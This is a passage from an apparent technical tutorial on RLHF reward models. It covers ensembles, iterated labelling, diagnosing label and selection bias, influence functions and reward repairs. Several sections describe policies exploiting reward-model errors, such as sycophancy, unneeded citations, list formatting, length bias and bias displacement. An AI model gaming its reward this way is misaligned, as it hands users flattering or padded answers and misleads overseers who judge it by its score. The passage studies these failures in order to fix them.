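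Weighting reduces precision, because $n$ weighted examples are roughly as informative as $n/C^2$ equally weighted ones. In this example, 10,000 labels would be only about as informative as 400. The weights are far more extreme for real text, because the probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If training makes each token of a 100-token response 10% more probable, the whole response becomes about 13,800 times as likely. Ackermann and colleagues therefore flatten the weights by raising them to the power of 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014.

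Their method trains the policy in stages of 100,000 samples. Between stages, it refits the reward model with new weights and makes the current policy the new reference for the KL penalty. In most of their experiments, a public reward model supplied the labels and evaluated the results. After three stages, a policy with 1 billion parameters beat the reference summary 73.6% of the time, compared with 62.9% after ordinary RLHF. Three other policies gained between 9 and 28 percentage points on the same task, but gains on a chatbot task were about 3 points. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and evaluated the summaries instead, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

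Most of the improvement may not come from the weights. In a comparison with one run per version, ordinary training reached a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the reference for the KL penalty while keeping the original reward model raised this to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% after two stages and 71.7% after three. The comparison is worth repeating with several runs of each version, since weights this close to equal barely change the loss.

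The method also requires the starting policy's probability for every labelled response. A team that generated the responses can calculate these probabilities, but a team that uses a public dataset often doesn't know which models wrote the responses. Importance weighting can't help in a region without labelled examples, so no choice of weights would have taught the third Sudoku reward model about grids ending in 2.

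### What sets the score where labels are missing

Chance partly determines how a reward model scores outputs that its labelled examples do not cover. For *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues pretrained the same language model five times, changing only the random seed, which determined the initial parameters and the sample of training text. They then trained five reward models from each version on the same labels. On held-out pairs from two sets of human preferences, the 25 models' accuracy had a standard deviation of less than 1 percentage point. But given the same 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time.

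Some of those choices were probably between responses of nearly equal quality, so the figure overstates the practical difference. But the reward models' rankings also diverged further as RLHF changed the policy, which is consistent with the policy's outputs moving away from the labelled data. Reward models that shared a pretraining run ranked outputs more similarly and tended to overrate the same ones.

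An *ensemble* combines the scores of several reward models, so that one model's accidental overestimate counts for less. The scores first need a common zero point, because models trained with the Bradley-Terry loss can each add a different constant to their scores for each prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this with a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero. They used best-of-N sampling to choose summaries and had a larger reward model compare them with the starting policy's. The chosen summaries won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble from one pretraining run and 90% with an ensemble from five runs.

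Ensembles can't remove errors that all their members share. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists, so the labels gave no obvious reason to favour lists. After RLHF, policies trained on three of the five reward models, and the policy trained on the ensemble, produced lists about half the time. In another task, where the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and lost their numbers, much like the two-token summaries described above. Reward models can therefore agree on a wrong score, although disagreement between them is still a useful warning that an output lies outside the labelled data.

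Reward models can also share errors because they share a base model. Christian and colleagues traced the different word preferences of Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models to the language models themselves. They used the exact solution of the RLHF objective in reverse. For any two policies $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, there is a reward that would turn the first into the second:

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi_2(y\mid x)}{\pi_1(y\mid x)} + \text{constant}.$$

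Words that neither model would ever produce can have extreme probability ratios, so the researchers weighted the logarithm of each ratio by the average of the two probabilities. They then asked for the greatest thing ever in one word. With Gemma as the first model and Llama as the second, "Freedom" had the highest score and "Love" the second lowest among more than 85,000 tokens. "Freedom" scored above "Love" in all 21 combinations of Llama and Gemma models they tested, and the gap generally widened with model size.

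The same pattern appeared in ten leading public reward models. Among the ten top-scoring words, the Gemma-based models had on average five about relationships and none about achievement or freedom, while the Llama-based models had 3.7 and 2.3, respectively. A large gap remained even between two reward models trained on more than 630,000 preferences. However, their training method also preserved the base model's ability to generate text and may have preserved the base model's bias too.

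Few preference pairs are about the greatest thing ever, so the labels probably constrain these scores only weakly, and much of the base model's tendency remains. One-word answers are also unlike most of what a reward model scores, but earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in longer answers. If all the reward models in an ensemble are built from the same base model, they are likely to share such preferences.

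### Labelling the policy's own outputs

The most direct way to fill a gap is to label the policy's current outputs. If it has started producing 3,000-word answers because the reward model overrates them, careful annotators will reject the bad ones, and the next reward model will score them lower. Each round of labels brings the coverage coefficient back towards 1, until further training changes the policy again.

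Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, simulated four such rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter reward model labelled responses to 1,000 prompts in place of the annotators, and much smaller reward models learned from its labels. In the first round, the true reward collapsed once the policy had moved far from its starting point. By the fourth round it no longer collapsed, and the gap between the learned and true rewards had narrowed. But most versions of the method gained little after the third round, and the learned reward still somewhat overestimated the true reward after the fourth.

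Training on the labels from all rounds worked better than training on only the latest labels or a fixed-size sample, at least partly because it provided more data. Restarting from the original policy in each round was most reliable, because policies that had exploited an early reward model often failed to recover.

Collecting labels in small, frequent batches can greatly reduce the number needed. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, updated both the reward model and a policy with 9 billion parameters after every 64 labels. For each prompt, the policy wrote 16 responses, an ensemble of 100 small networks predicted the outcome of every possible comparison, and the researchers requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method performed as well as training on 200,000 labels of the starting policy's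 outputs. Random pairs of fresh responses also did much better than the fixed batch, so the choice of pairs explains only part of the gain. The researchers project a thousandfold saving at a million labels, but this extrapolates far beyond their data.

These results look more favourable to uncertainty-based selection than those of Melikidze and colleagues, who found that it brought no clear benefit and mostly chose responses from small, older models. Here, all 16 candidates came from the current policy, so even the uncertain pairs were relevant to training that policy.

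In both simulations, the same model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the evaluation treated any bias in that model as correct. The simulations show that new labels can fill gaps in coverage, but they don't test what happens when annotators are wrong.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of a Meta model that plays fictional characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta updated the human preference data for each round of development. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement. The exception, version 12, reduced the average engagement of active users by 2.9% in a week-long trial. On prompts from users, the reward model rated version 12 above the previous version 70.7% of the time, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, the figure for version 12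 was only 43.7%.

Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the policy into a region where the reward model was unreliable. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large difference between the two sets of prompts, as a warning sign. The threshold comes from a small number of releases, and engagement is a doubtful measure of quality, but other teams can easily compare prompt sets in the same way. Even with fresh labels, the team still had to watch for shortcuts, so it filtered pairs by differences in length and number of emojis, and tracked such features in the labels and in the outputs of each training stage.

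If annotators share a bias, fresh labels will repeat it. In the earlier example of the worthless compliment, with an advantage of 0.2 and $\beta = 10$, suppose a team restarts from the original policy in every round. Each round then raises the share of responses with a compliment from 10% to 45%. If each round instead continues from the last policy and measures the KL penalty from there, the share reaches 45% after one round, 86% after two and 98% after three.

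Later rounds may even contain a larger share of wrong labels, because once the policy has stopped making the mistakes that annotators notice, most of the remaining mistakes are ones they miss. Pang and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that RLHF amplified one-sided political views and attributed this to the selection of annotators. Pang and colleagues also warn that labels can be too expensive for frequent rounds, since judging translations, for example, may require professional translators. A team that saves money by hiring people who know only the target language may get new labels that reward fluent mistranslations.

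## Tracing a wrong reward to its cause

Matched pairs can show that a reward model favours a worthless feature, but they don't show why. The preference could come from wrong labels, a skewed choice of examples, gaps in the data or the training run itself. Five tests help to separate these causes:

1. Have careful experts relabel a random sample without seeing the old labels, and check which way the labels change.
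2. Count how often the feature appears in chosen and rejected responses, overall and for each source of responses.
3. Have the usual annotators label a randomly chosen control sample, and train a new reward model on it.
4. Have the experts label the policy's latest outputs.
5. Train the reward model again with other random seeds and other base models.

The table shows what to expect from each cause if it acts alone.

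| Cause | 1. Relabelling | 2. Counts | 3. Control sample | 4. Latest outputs | 5. New runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label errors | Equal error rates for and against the feature | Small gap or none | Fault usually disappears, as chance errors rarely repeat | Similar errors on old and new outputs | Fault persists |
| Systematic label errors | Mostly errors in the feature's favour | Gap remains within each source | Fault remains | Similar errors on old and new outputs | Fault persists |
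| Example selection | Few errors, or equal rates | Gap often shrinks within each source | Fault disappears | Similar errors on old and new outputs | Fault persists |
| Missing coverage | Few errors | Feature is rare or absent | Fault remains if the sample has the same gap | Errors mainly on new outputs | Fault often varies |
| Seed or base model | Few errors | Small gap or none | Fault remains | Errors on either kind of output | Fault varies |

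To see how the tests work together, suppose a chatbot for health questions has started citing studies in answers that don't need them. In matched pairs, an unnecessary citation raises the reward by 0.70 on average, but careful judges see no value in it. The team trained the reward model on 10,000 pairs, each with one answer from a strong model and one from a weak model. The team also has held-out pairs of the same kind, labelled by the same annotators.

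### Relabelling a random sample

The team randomly selects 400 held-out pairs in which exactly one answer cites a study. It randomizes the order of the answers in each pair and mixes in other pairs so that the experts can't guess the purpose.

The annotators had chosen the citing answer in 280 of the 400 pairs. The experts reverse 70 labels, 52 of which had favoured the citing answer and 18 the plain one. The citing answer's share of wins falls from 70% to 61.5%.

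Comparing 52 with 18 can be misleading, because random errors don't always produce equal numbers of corrections. If careful judges preferred the citing answer in 70% of 400 pairs and random errors flipped 20% of the labels, the experts would correct 56 labels towards the citing answer and 24 away from it. The team should compare error rates instead. In its sample, the annotators were wrong on 52 of the 154 pairs where the experts preferred the plain answer (34%), but on only 18 of the 246 where they preferred the citing one (7%). Uniform random errors would make these rates equal. Correcting such errors would also move the citing answer's share further from 50%, but here the corrections moved it closer.

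Published audits rarely report the direction of the errors. In *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024) had three members of their lab relabel 160 random pairs from HH-RLHF. By majority vote, the three reversed 25% of the labels and judged both responses bad in another 25% of pairs. The original annotators had no "both are bad" option, so their labels on those pairs may have been arbitrary or based on trivial details. The original labels could have influenced the relabelers, because the answer options included "chosen is better" and "rejected is better", and the paper doesn't say whether those labels were hidden.

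*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports a lower error rate in the helpfulness part of the same dataset, where people judged 13 of 100 random pairs to be mislabelled and 18 to be ties. The two audits used different pairs, judges and answer options, so neither gives a definitive error rate.

The team needs a random sample to estimate how common errors are. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) first checked only labels that a program had flagged as suspicious, and estimated that 6% of the labels in the validation set of ImageNet, an image dataset, were wrong. Experts then found that about 16% of the unflagged images they checked were also mislabelled, which raised the estimate to nearly 20%. Flagging is more useful for finding labels to correct. In a commercial project described in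 *Generalizable Error Modeling for Human Data Annotation* (2023), about 10% of randomly audited labels were wrong, and checking the labels with the highest predicted chance of error found mistakes much sooner.

Experts make mistakes too. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that when the human judges' reliability is unknown, one label per output generally isn't enough to determine the true accuracy without further assumptions. Having two experts judge each pair and a third settle disagreements helps to estimate and reduce their errors, unless all the experts share the annotators' bias.

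### Counting the feature in each source

The second test uses labels the team already has. The strong model won 69% of the 10,000 training pairs. It cited a study in 60% of its answers, compared with 20% for the weak model. The table shows the share of answers with a citation.

| Answers | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 51% | 29% | 22 points |
| Strong model only | 63% | 53% | 10 points |
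| Weak model only | 25% | 18% | 7 points |

Much of the overall gap comes from the difference between the models, but chosen answers also cite studies more often than rejected answers from the same model. This remaining gap could mean that annotators favour citations or that a model's better answers contain more of them. The relabelling supports the first explanation, because the annotators made far more errors in favour of answers that cite studies than against them.

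*More is Less* (2025) gives a practical reason to separate the sources. In its experiments, models trained to resist harmful requests were safer when the training pairs were written by a single model than when the pairs mixed sources. The paper suggests that mixed pairs let a model exploit superficial patterns. General performance was about the same with both kinds of data.

A team that doesn't yet know which features to count can find candidates in its preference data with the method from *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026). The method converts each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, subtracts one response's list from the other's in each pair, and trains a sparse autoencoder on the differences. The autoencoder learns 32 features, of which about four are active in a typical pair. One language model names each feature after reading pairs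 that strongly activate it, and another checks the name on new pairs. A regression then estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of being preferred when length is held constant.

The first part of the method identifies what Movva and colleagues call *measurable preferences*, the ways in which responses differ enough for annotators to express a preference. This part doesn't use labels, so a team can check for missing variation before paying for any. The regression then estimates *expressed preferences*, the features that predict the annotators' choices.

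In Chatbot Arena, refusing a request lowered a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points, and the strongest examples were pairs in which users preferred an unsafe answer to a proper refusal. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs that showed this pattern most strongly and trained a new reward model. Accuracy on the safety part of RewardBench 2 rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, with no clear loss on other parts. This result is stronger evidence than a correlation would be that those labels affected the reward.

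Another result shows that knowing which feature is penalised isn't enough to identify the cause. In Community Alignment, a dataset about values, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points. The annotators probably weren't hostile to the subject, since 75% of them described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts. A reward model could still learn to penalise it where it is relevant, and the cause would then be the choice of prompts.

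The 32 features captured 67% of a conventional reward model's improvement over guessing, so they leave out part of what influenced the labels. Movva and colleagues also excluded questions with objectively correct answers, partly because their text representation was unlikely to capture correctness. The method is therefore a poor way to find out whether annotators miss factual errors.

*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) uses language models to summarise a dataset as written principles that people can inspect. Movva and colleagues report that their own method found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences.

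A dataset may contain shortcuts even if an automatic search finds none. *UNMASK* tested 95 candidate features in the part of RewardBench 2 about following precise instructions, and none was significant. That part may have no shortcuts, or it may have only shortcuts that the tested features can't express.

### A random control sample

For the third test, the team draws 5,000 new prompts at random from users' requests. It takes two random answers to each prompt, both from the strong model for half of the prompts and both from the weak model for the rest. The usual annotators label every pair, and the team discards none.

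In 2,000 of the control pairs, exactly one of the two answers cites a study, and the annotators choose that answer in 1,200 pairs, or 60%. When experts relabel 400 of these pairs, they choose the answer with the citation in 50%. A reward model trained on the annotators' labels for the control pairs gives citations an advantage of 0.41, compared with 0.70 for the original model. The choice of examples therefore explains part of the wrong reward, and the annotators' preference for citations explains most of the rest.

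The new reward model was trained on half as much data, which could itself change the result, since Christian and colleagues found that the base model had more influence when there were fewer preference pairs. The fair comparison is therefore with a reward model trained on 5,000 random pairs from the original data. If that model gives citations an advantage of 0.68, the smaller sample explains almost none of the drop to 0.41.

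The control labels are also useful for later training. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found that choosing pairs by their expected usefulness was little or no better than choosing them at random when a policy learned from its own fresh outputs. The study tested only one selection method and models with at most 7 billion parameters, but it suggests that a random sample doesn't waste much of the labelling budget.

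### New outputs and new training runs

The team checks for missing coverage by having experts label 400 pairs of the policy's latest answers, where again exactly one answer in each pair has a citation. The reward model disagrees with the experts on 124 of these pairs (31%), compared with 112 of the 400 held-out pairs (28%). The 3-point difference is smaller than its standard error of 3.2 points, so it isn't evidence of a coverage problem. Coverage would be the more likely cause if the policy had begun to write answers with ten citations and the reward model was wrong mainly on those.

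A reward model can make more errors on new outputs even when its training data covers them, because a policy's answers can become more alike in quality as it trains, and close pairs are harder for any reward model to rank. To account for this, the team should compare old and new pairs in which the experts saw similar differences in quality, and check whether the errors consistently favour the same feature.

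In the last test, the team trains reward models from three base models on the original data, using three random seeds for each. All nine score responses with citations 0.61 to 0.78 points higher, so the data is the most likely cause.

Training on shuffled labels is a useful extra check. When Wu reversed half of the labels at random, the reward model's scores still correlated with response length at 0.39. If a reward model trained on shuffled labels still favours citations in matched pairs, the base model or the training method is a likely cause.

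### Costs and sample sizes

The counts and new training runs require computing time but no new labels, so a team can do them first. *Skywork-Reward-V2* estimated a cost of $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, and at that rate the 5,000 control labels would cost $500 to $3,500. Expert labels cost more. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, experts spent 13 times as long on each image as ordinary annotators did. If the same ratio held for text and hourly pay were equal, two expert labels for each of the 1,200 pairs would cost about $3,000 to $22,000.

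Smaller samples would save money but might miss the bias. With 100 relabelled pairs instead of 400, the team would expect about 13 corrections against the citing answer and 4 or 5 in its favour, which is only two standard errors from an even split. For the control sample, the standard error of a feature's advantage in log-odds is about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,p\,(1-p)}},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs that differ in the feature and $p$ is the feature's win rate. With 2,000 such pairs and a 60% win rate, the advantage is 0.41 with a margin of error of 0.09. With 200 pairs, the margin would be 0.28, too wide to separate 0.41 reliably from the original 0.70.

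How many pairs the team has to collect depends on how often responses differ in the feature. Ferrara and colleagues found that the two responses differed clearly in length in 58.7% of MultiPref judgements, excluding ties, but that only one of the two had Markdown formatting in 26.4%. The team would therefore need about 1,500 random judgements to get 400 that reveal a preference about formatting.

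Features that usually occur together need even larger samples. Suppose that longer answers also tend to contain more citations. To separate the two, the team needs pairs in which the answer with more citations is the shorter one. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) gives a formula for the share of pairs in which two features point in opposite directions:

$$\frac12 - \frac{\arcsin\rho}{\pi},$$

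where $\rho$ is the correlation between the differences in the two features. This holds if the differences follow bell curves. The share is 50% when the features are unrelated but only 14% at a correlation of 0.9, so finding 400 such pairs would take about 2,800 random ones.

### When several causes act together

The team used the relabelled samples to estimate the effects of annotation and selection separately. The table shows how often the citing answer wins, with its advantage in log-odds in brackets.

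| | Annotators' labels | Experts' labels |
|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 70% (0.85) | 61.5% (0.47) |
| Control pairs | 60% (0.41) | 50% (0) |

Correcting the labels alone reduces the advantage by 0.38, and changing the selection alone reduces it by 0.44. Doing both removes all 0.85 points. The original reward model's advantage is smaller, at 0.70, because the model can partly detect quality and so relies less on citations. If the team had run only one of the tests, it might have attributed the whole fault to one cause.

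The effects don't always add up this way. Suppose annotators give a worthless feature an advantage of 0.4, and the team keeps only pairs on which two annotators agree, which doubles the advantage to 0.8. Removing the filter alone reduces the advantage by 0.4, while correcting the labels alone reduces it by 0.8. These reductions add up to 1.2, more than the full advantage of 0.8, because the filter does harm only when the labels are biased. Testing all four combinations of old and new labels with old and new selection reveals such interactions.

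Evidence from finished policies is harder to interpret because policy training adds another possible cause. Shapira and colleagues describe most earlier evidence that RLHF increases sycophancy as observational. This evidence often doesn't show whether the learned reward, the training algorithm or an interaction between them was responsible. A team can reduce this uncertainty by testing the reward model before training a policy.

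### Finding the labels responsible

Relabelling a sample can show that annotators erred, but it doesn't show which of the other training labels support the fault. *Influence functions* estimate how much each training label raises or lowers the reward model's error on a small set of trusted pairs. The influence of training pair $i$ is

$$I_i = -\,\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i.$$

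Here $\nabla \ell_i$ is the gradient of the pair's loss with respect to the model's parameters, and $\nabla L_{\text{trusted}}$ is the gradient of the total loss on the trusted set. The matrix $H$ measures the curvature of the training loss, which determines how far the parameters would move if the pair had slightly more weight. A positive result means that giving the pair more weight would increase the loss on the trusted set.

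Consider a reward model with only one parameter, the bonus for a citation. Its training data contains 100 pairs, and the citing answer wins 70 of them, so the bonus is 0.85. In a trusted set of ten pairs, each kind of answer wins five. The total trusted gradient is $5 \times 0.7 - 5 \times 0.3 = 2.0$, and the curvature is $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$. A training label that favours the citing answer has a gradient of −0.3, so its influence is

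$$-\frac{2.0 \times (-0.3)}{0.21} \approx 2.9.$$

Adding one more such label to the 100 would therefore raise the trusted loss by about 0.029.

All 70 labels in favour of the citing answer have the same influence, including those that are correct. A real reward model has far more parameters and can distinguish pairs better, but even there a high influence means only that a label supports a pattern that the trusted set contradicts. The label itself may be correct. Experts must check the flagged pairs to find out whether the annotators erred or the selection was skewed.

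Min and colleagues tested influence functions on reward models built from Llama-3-8B. They took 15,000 pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses in one experiment, and 4.17% to favour sycophantic responses in another. The trusted set for the first experiment contained 2,629 pairs in which the preferred response was concise, and the set for the second contained 171 pairs in which it was helpful and not sycophantic. They measured detection by the AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random reversed label as more suspicious than a random unreversed one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

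| Planted bias | Influence functions | Detectors using distance or model confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.80 | About 0.6 |
| Sycophancy | 0.71 | About 0.6 |

Influence functions also detected reversed labels better than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which judged the pairs after seeing a few examples. At the same false alarm rate, influence functions detected 5.3% more of the reversed labels than GPT-4o did for length and 14.8% more for sycophancy.

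An AUC of 0.80 still means many false alarms when few labels are wrong. If the scores of reversed and unreversed labels followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught half of the 984 labels reversed for length would also flag about 1,640 labels the researchers had not reversed, more than three quarters of all those flagged.

The planted biases also made the task easier than a real investigation, because the researchers knew which bias to look for and built a trusted set that opposed it. They then tested the original dataset without reversing any labels. Of the 100 pairs that influence functions ranked as most harmful for length, people judged 47 mislabelled, 38 correct and 15 tied. The random sample had only 13 mislabelled pairs, so the method also finds naturally occurring errors, though more than half of the pairs it flagged weren't errors.

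Fifty trusted pairs were enough to detect the planted biases, but they had to resemble the training data. When Min and colleagues used trusted pairs from HelpSteer2, the AUC fell to 0.62. Processing 100,000 training pairs took about 11 hours, most of it spent calculating and compressing the gradients.

The benefit was less clear in Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025), *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*. They used about 8,500 preferences between short summaries, planted no bias, and removed the 10% of training pairs that influence functions ranked as most harmful. The reward model's accuracy rose by 1.5%, which was not statistically significant. Their 100 reference pairs came from the ordinary held-out labels rather than from experts. Reference pairs like these can help find labels that contradict the annotators' usual judgement, but not mistakes the annotators share.

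Methods without a trusted set have the same weakness. *Self-influence* measures how strongly a training label affects the model's loss on that same example. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) used it to look for labels that the researchers had changed at random. Isolated errors tend to score high because little else in the data supports them, but shared errors support one another and so tend to score lower.

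A method can also appear to trace a fault without identifying its cause. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) used reinforcement learning to strengthen a planted habit in a policy, which was to answer one nonsense word with another. Nautiyal then tried to trace the habit to the training outputs responsible for it. Ranking training steps by the size of their gradients, with no information about the habit, did more than four times as well as chance, and in two of three runs it matched or beat the best method aimed at the habit. Results for individual outputs changed from one run to the next. The experiment used a policy, but comparing methods with a gradient-size ranking would also be useful for reward models, and Min and colleagues' baselines did not include one.

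A wrong reward also can't always be traced to a few labels. Nautiyal cites 2026 research which found that the causes of sycophancy were spread across a preference dataset, so filtering them out would have removed much of the data.

The most direct check is to remove the suspected examples and retrain. In an earlier version of Nautiyal's experiment, removing the outputs known to have earned the planted reward reduced the frequency of the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points. Removing the same number of other outputs at random had no effect. In the citation case, the team could remove the 500 most suspicious pairs and compare the new reward model with several others, each trained after removing 500 random pairs in which the citing answer won. If the advantage of citations falls equally in both cases, the team has used the influence scores to find labels that favour citations, but not the most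 harmful ones.

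## Repairing the reward and checking the repair

Each cause calls for a different repair:

- For random label errors, collect more labels, or correct the loss if the error rate is known and roughly uniform.
- For systematic label errors, have people with more time or knowledge relabel the affected pairs.
- For biased example selection, train on randomly chosen pairs from a single source, and weight volunteered ratings by the inverse of the chance that a user gives one.
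- For missing coverage, label the policy's latest outputs in repeated rounds.
- For an error that comes from the seed or base model, change the base model or combine reward models built from several.

The health chatbot's team needs two of these repairs, because both its annotators and its choice of pairs favoured citations. If new labels cost too much or every available annotator shares the bias, a developer can train on rewritten examples or edit the reward itself. Editing the reward is cheap, but it can remove a measured bias and still produce a worse policy.

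### Subtracting a feature

The simplest edit subtracts the feature's estimated contribution from the score:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - g\,\phi(x,y),$$

where $\phi$ measures the feature, such as the number of words, and $g$ is the reward for each unit of it. Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, tested a fixed penalty of 0.001 per character, under which an answer loses half a point for every extra 500 characters.

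*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses data to estimate how much length contributes to reward. For each response, it takes the responses closest in length (a fixed share of the dataset), fits a line that predicts reward from length, and subtracts the predicted reward. The fit gives the closest responses the most weight, and repeated fits reduce the weight of outliers. The method assumes that length is unrelated to quality, so if longer answers are better, it removes reward they deserve.

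Shinoda and colleagues applied this method to a reward model called FsfairX and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of right and wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 88% to 60% when the right answer had the more elaborate style, and rose from 50% to 80% when the wrong answer did. Overall accuracy stayed at 71%, so the total alone would not have revealed that the bias had reversed.

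The estimate can also be wrong because it pools answers to different prompts. Suppose essays average 600 words and score 6 on average, factual answers average 100 words and score 1, and length makes no difference to the score among answers to the same prompt. A straight line fitted to all the answers has a slope of 0.01 points per word. Subtracting this length effect from the scores puts a 700-word essay 2 points below an equally good 500-word one, even though the original reward model had no length bias.

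*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of failure in a test of the calibration method on five reward models, with 64 responses to each prompt. On general requests, the method reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length across all prompts from 0.32 to 0.04. Among responses to the same prompt, which are the ones that best-of-N sampling compares, the average strength rose from 0.10 to 0.12. The method slightly improved the chosen responses for two reward models and made them worse for two others. For one of those two, accuracy on school mathematics also fell from 71.5% to 67.9%. The researchers used the same settings for every reward model, so tuning might have helped.

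### Intervening inside the reward model

An *inference-time intervention* changes the reward model's internal activity while it scores a response, without retraining it. Fein and colleagues average the final-layer activity for padded correct answers and for concise ones, and take the difference between the two averages as a direction for length. If $p$ is this direction, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the activity for a new response, the intervention replaces $h$ with

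$$h' = h - \alpha\,(p\cdot h)\,p,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. At $\alpha = 1$ it removes everything that lies along the direction. If the last layer computes the reward as $w\cdot h$, the reward changes by $-\alpha(p\cdot h)(w\cdot p)$. This is again feature subtraction, but with the network's own activity in place of a word count.

Removing the length direction reduced length bias in both old and new reward models. An older model favoured long answers, while several newer ones had overcorrected and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long right one. A similar intervention reduced a bias against hedging, which had lowered accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average when the correct answer began with an expression of doubt. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by at most 0.8 points.

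It did not work for sycophancy, because the researchers could not reduce agreement with users' wrong answers without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing some other harm. The right strength also varied between models. One test measured whether reward models scored statements of high confidence higher when the models could identify the correct answer. Full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another.

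Shinoda and colleagues instead change individual neurons. They find the neurons whose activity correlates most strongly with length, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text or words repeated from the prompt, and set each one to its median value. These neurons then have the same activity for both responses in a pair, so they can't directly raise one response's reward above the other's. The method changed 1.7% of the neurons in one reward model and 0.085% in another.

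Policies trained on preferences from the edited reward models usually did slightly better on AlpacaEval 2. The intervention had fewer side effects than subtracting length, but it also changed less. The second reward model scored the longer response higher in 63% of pairs both before and after the intervention.

### Scoring against written criteria

A developer can also replace the single learned score with a weighted sum of scores on written criteria:

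$$r(x,y) = \sum_k w_k\,s_k(x,y),$$

where $s_k$ is a language model's score for criterion $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, used a language model to turn the constitution that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models into 329 criteria, and used 89 of them in their experiments. They asked three models, Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B, to rank responses according to the constitution, and fitted a set of weights to each model's rankings.

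The constitution discourages sycophancy, but the fitted weight for sycophancy was positive for Gemma. It was near zero for Qwen and negative for GPT-OSS. An ordinary reward model fitted to Gemma's rankings might have learned the same preference without anyone noticing. Here the researchers could see the weight and change it.

To measure the effect, they asked each trained model to rate the same text out of five, once after the user claimed to like it and once after the user claimed to dislike it. A stronger penalty on sycophancy substantially narrowed the gap between the two ratings for all three models. The models had trained on poems and mathematical solutions, but the gap also narrowed for arguments. Some of the gap remained, partly because the language model that scored sycophancy made mistakes.

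A developer can also constrain the weights in advance so that no undesirable behaviour gets a positive weight. The researchers tested the criteria without this constraint by altering preference labels to favour job recommendations that matched gender stereotypes. Policies trained with ordinary reward models learned the bias, while those trained with the criteria changed little. One criterion covered unequal treatment, but none recorded which gender benefited, so the reward could not directly favour the stereotype.

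These policies learned by imitating the highest-scoring response from a fixed set of candidates. Reinforcement learning lets a policy search for new ways to raise the score, so it might exploit errors in the scoring or behaviours that the criteria leave out.

### Why a clean audit is not enough

Lamparth and colleagues define the *audit distribution* as the data on which a team measures a repair, such as a benchmark or a set of held-out pairs. The *policy-induced distribution* is the set of responses a policy writes after training on a reward. The researchers classify a repair by comparing a policy trained on the repaired reward with one trained on the original.

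| True reward | Other worthless features unchanged | Another worthless feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful removal | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No useful effect | Displacement |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful displacement |

*Displacement*, which the paper calls bias substitution, occurs when training exploits a different worthless feature once the original one no longer raises the reward. The formal definition counts any change in another worthless feature, even a decrease that a developer might welcome.

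The researchers prove that audit data can't always distinguish these outcomes. A simplified version of their proof uses a reward that adds up an answer's length, confidence and accuracy, though only accuracy matters. The three features are unrelated in the audit data, so the team can measure the effect of length and subtract it exactly. In the audit, the corrected reward no longer depends on length and still increases with accuracy.

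The effect on a policy depends on how the features are correlated in the answers it wrote before training. If each feature follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, training raises a feature's average by $\beta$ times its covariance with the reward. Removing length from the reward therefore changes every other feature's average by $-\beta$ times its correlation with length. The table shows three starting policies at $\beta = 1$.

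| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful removal |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful displacement |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

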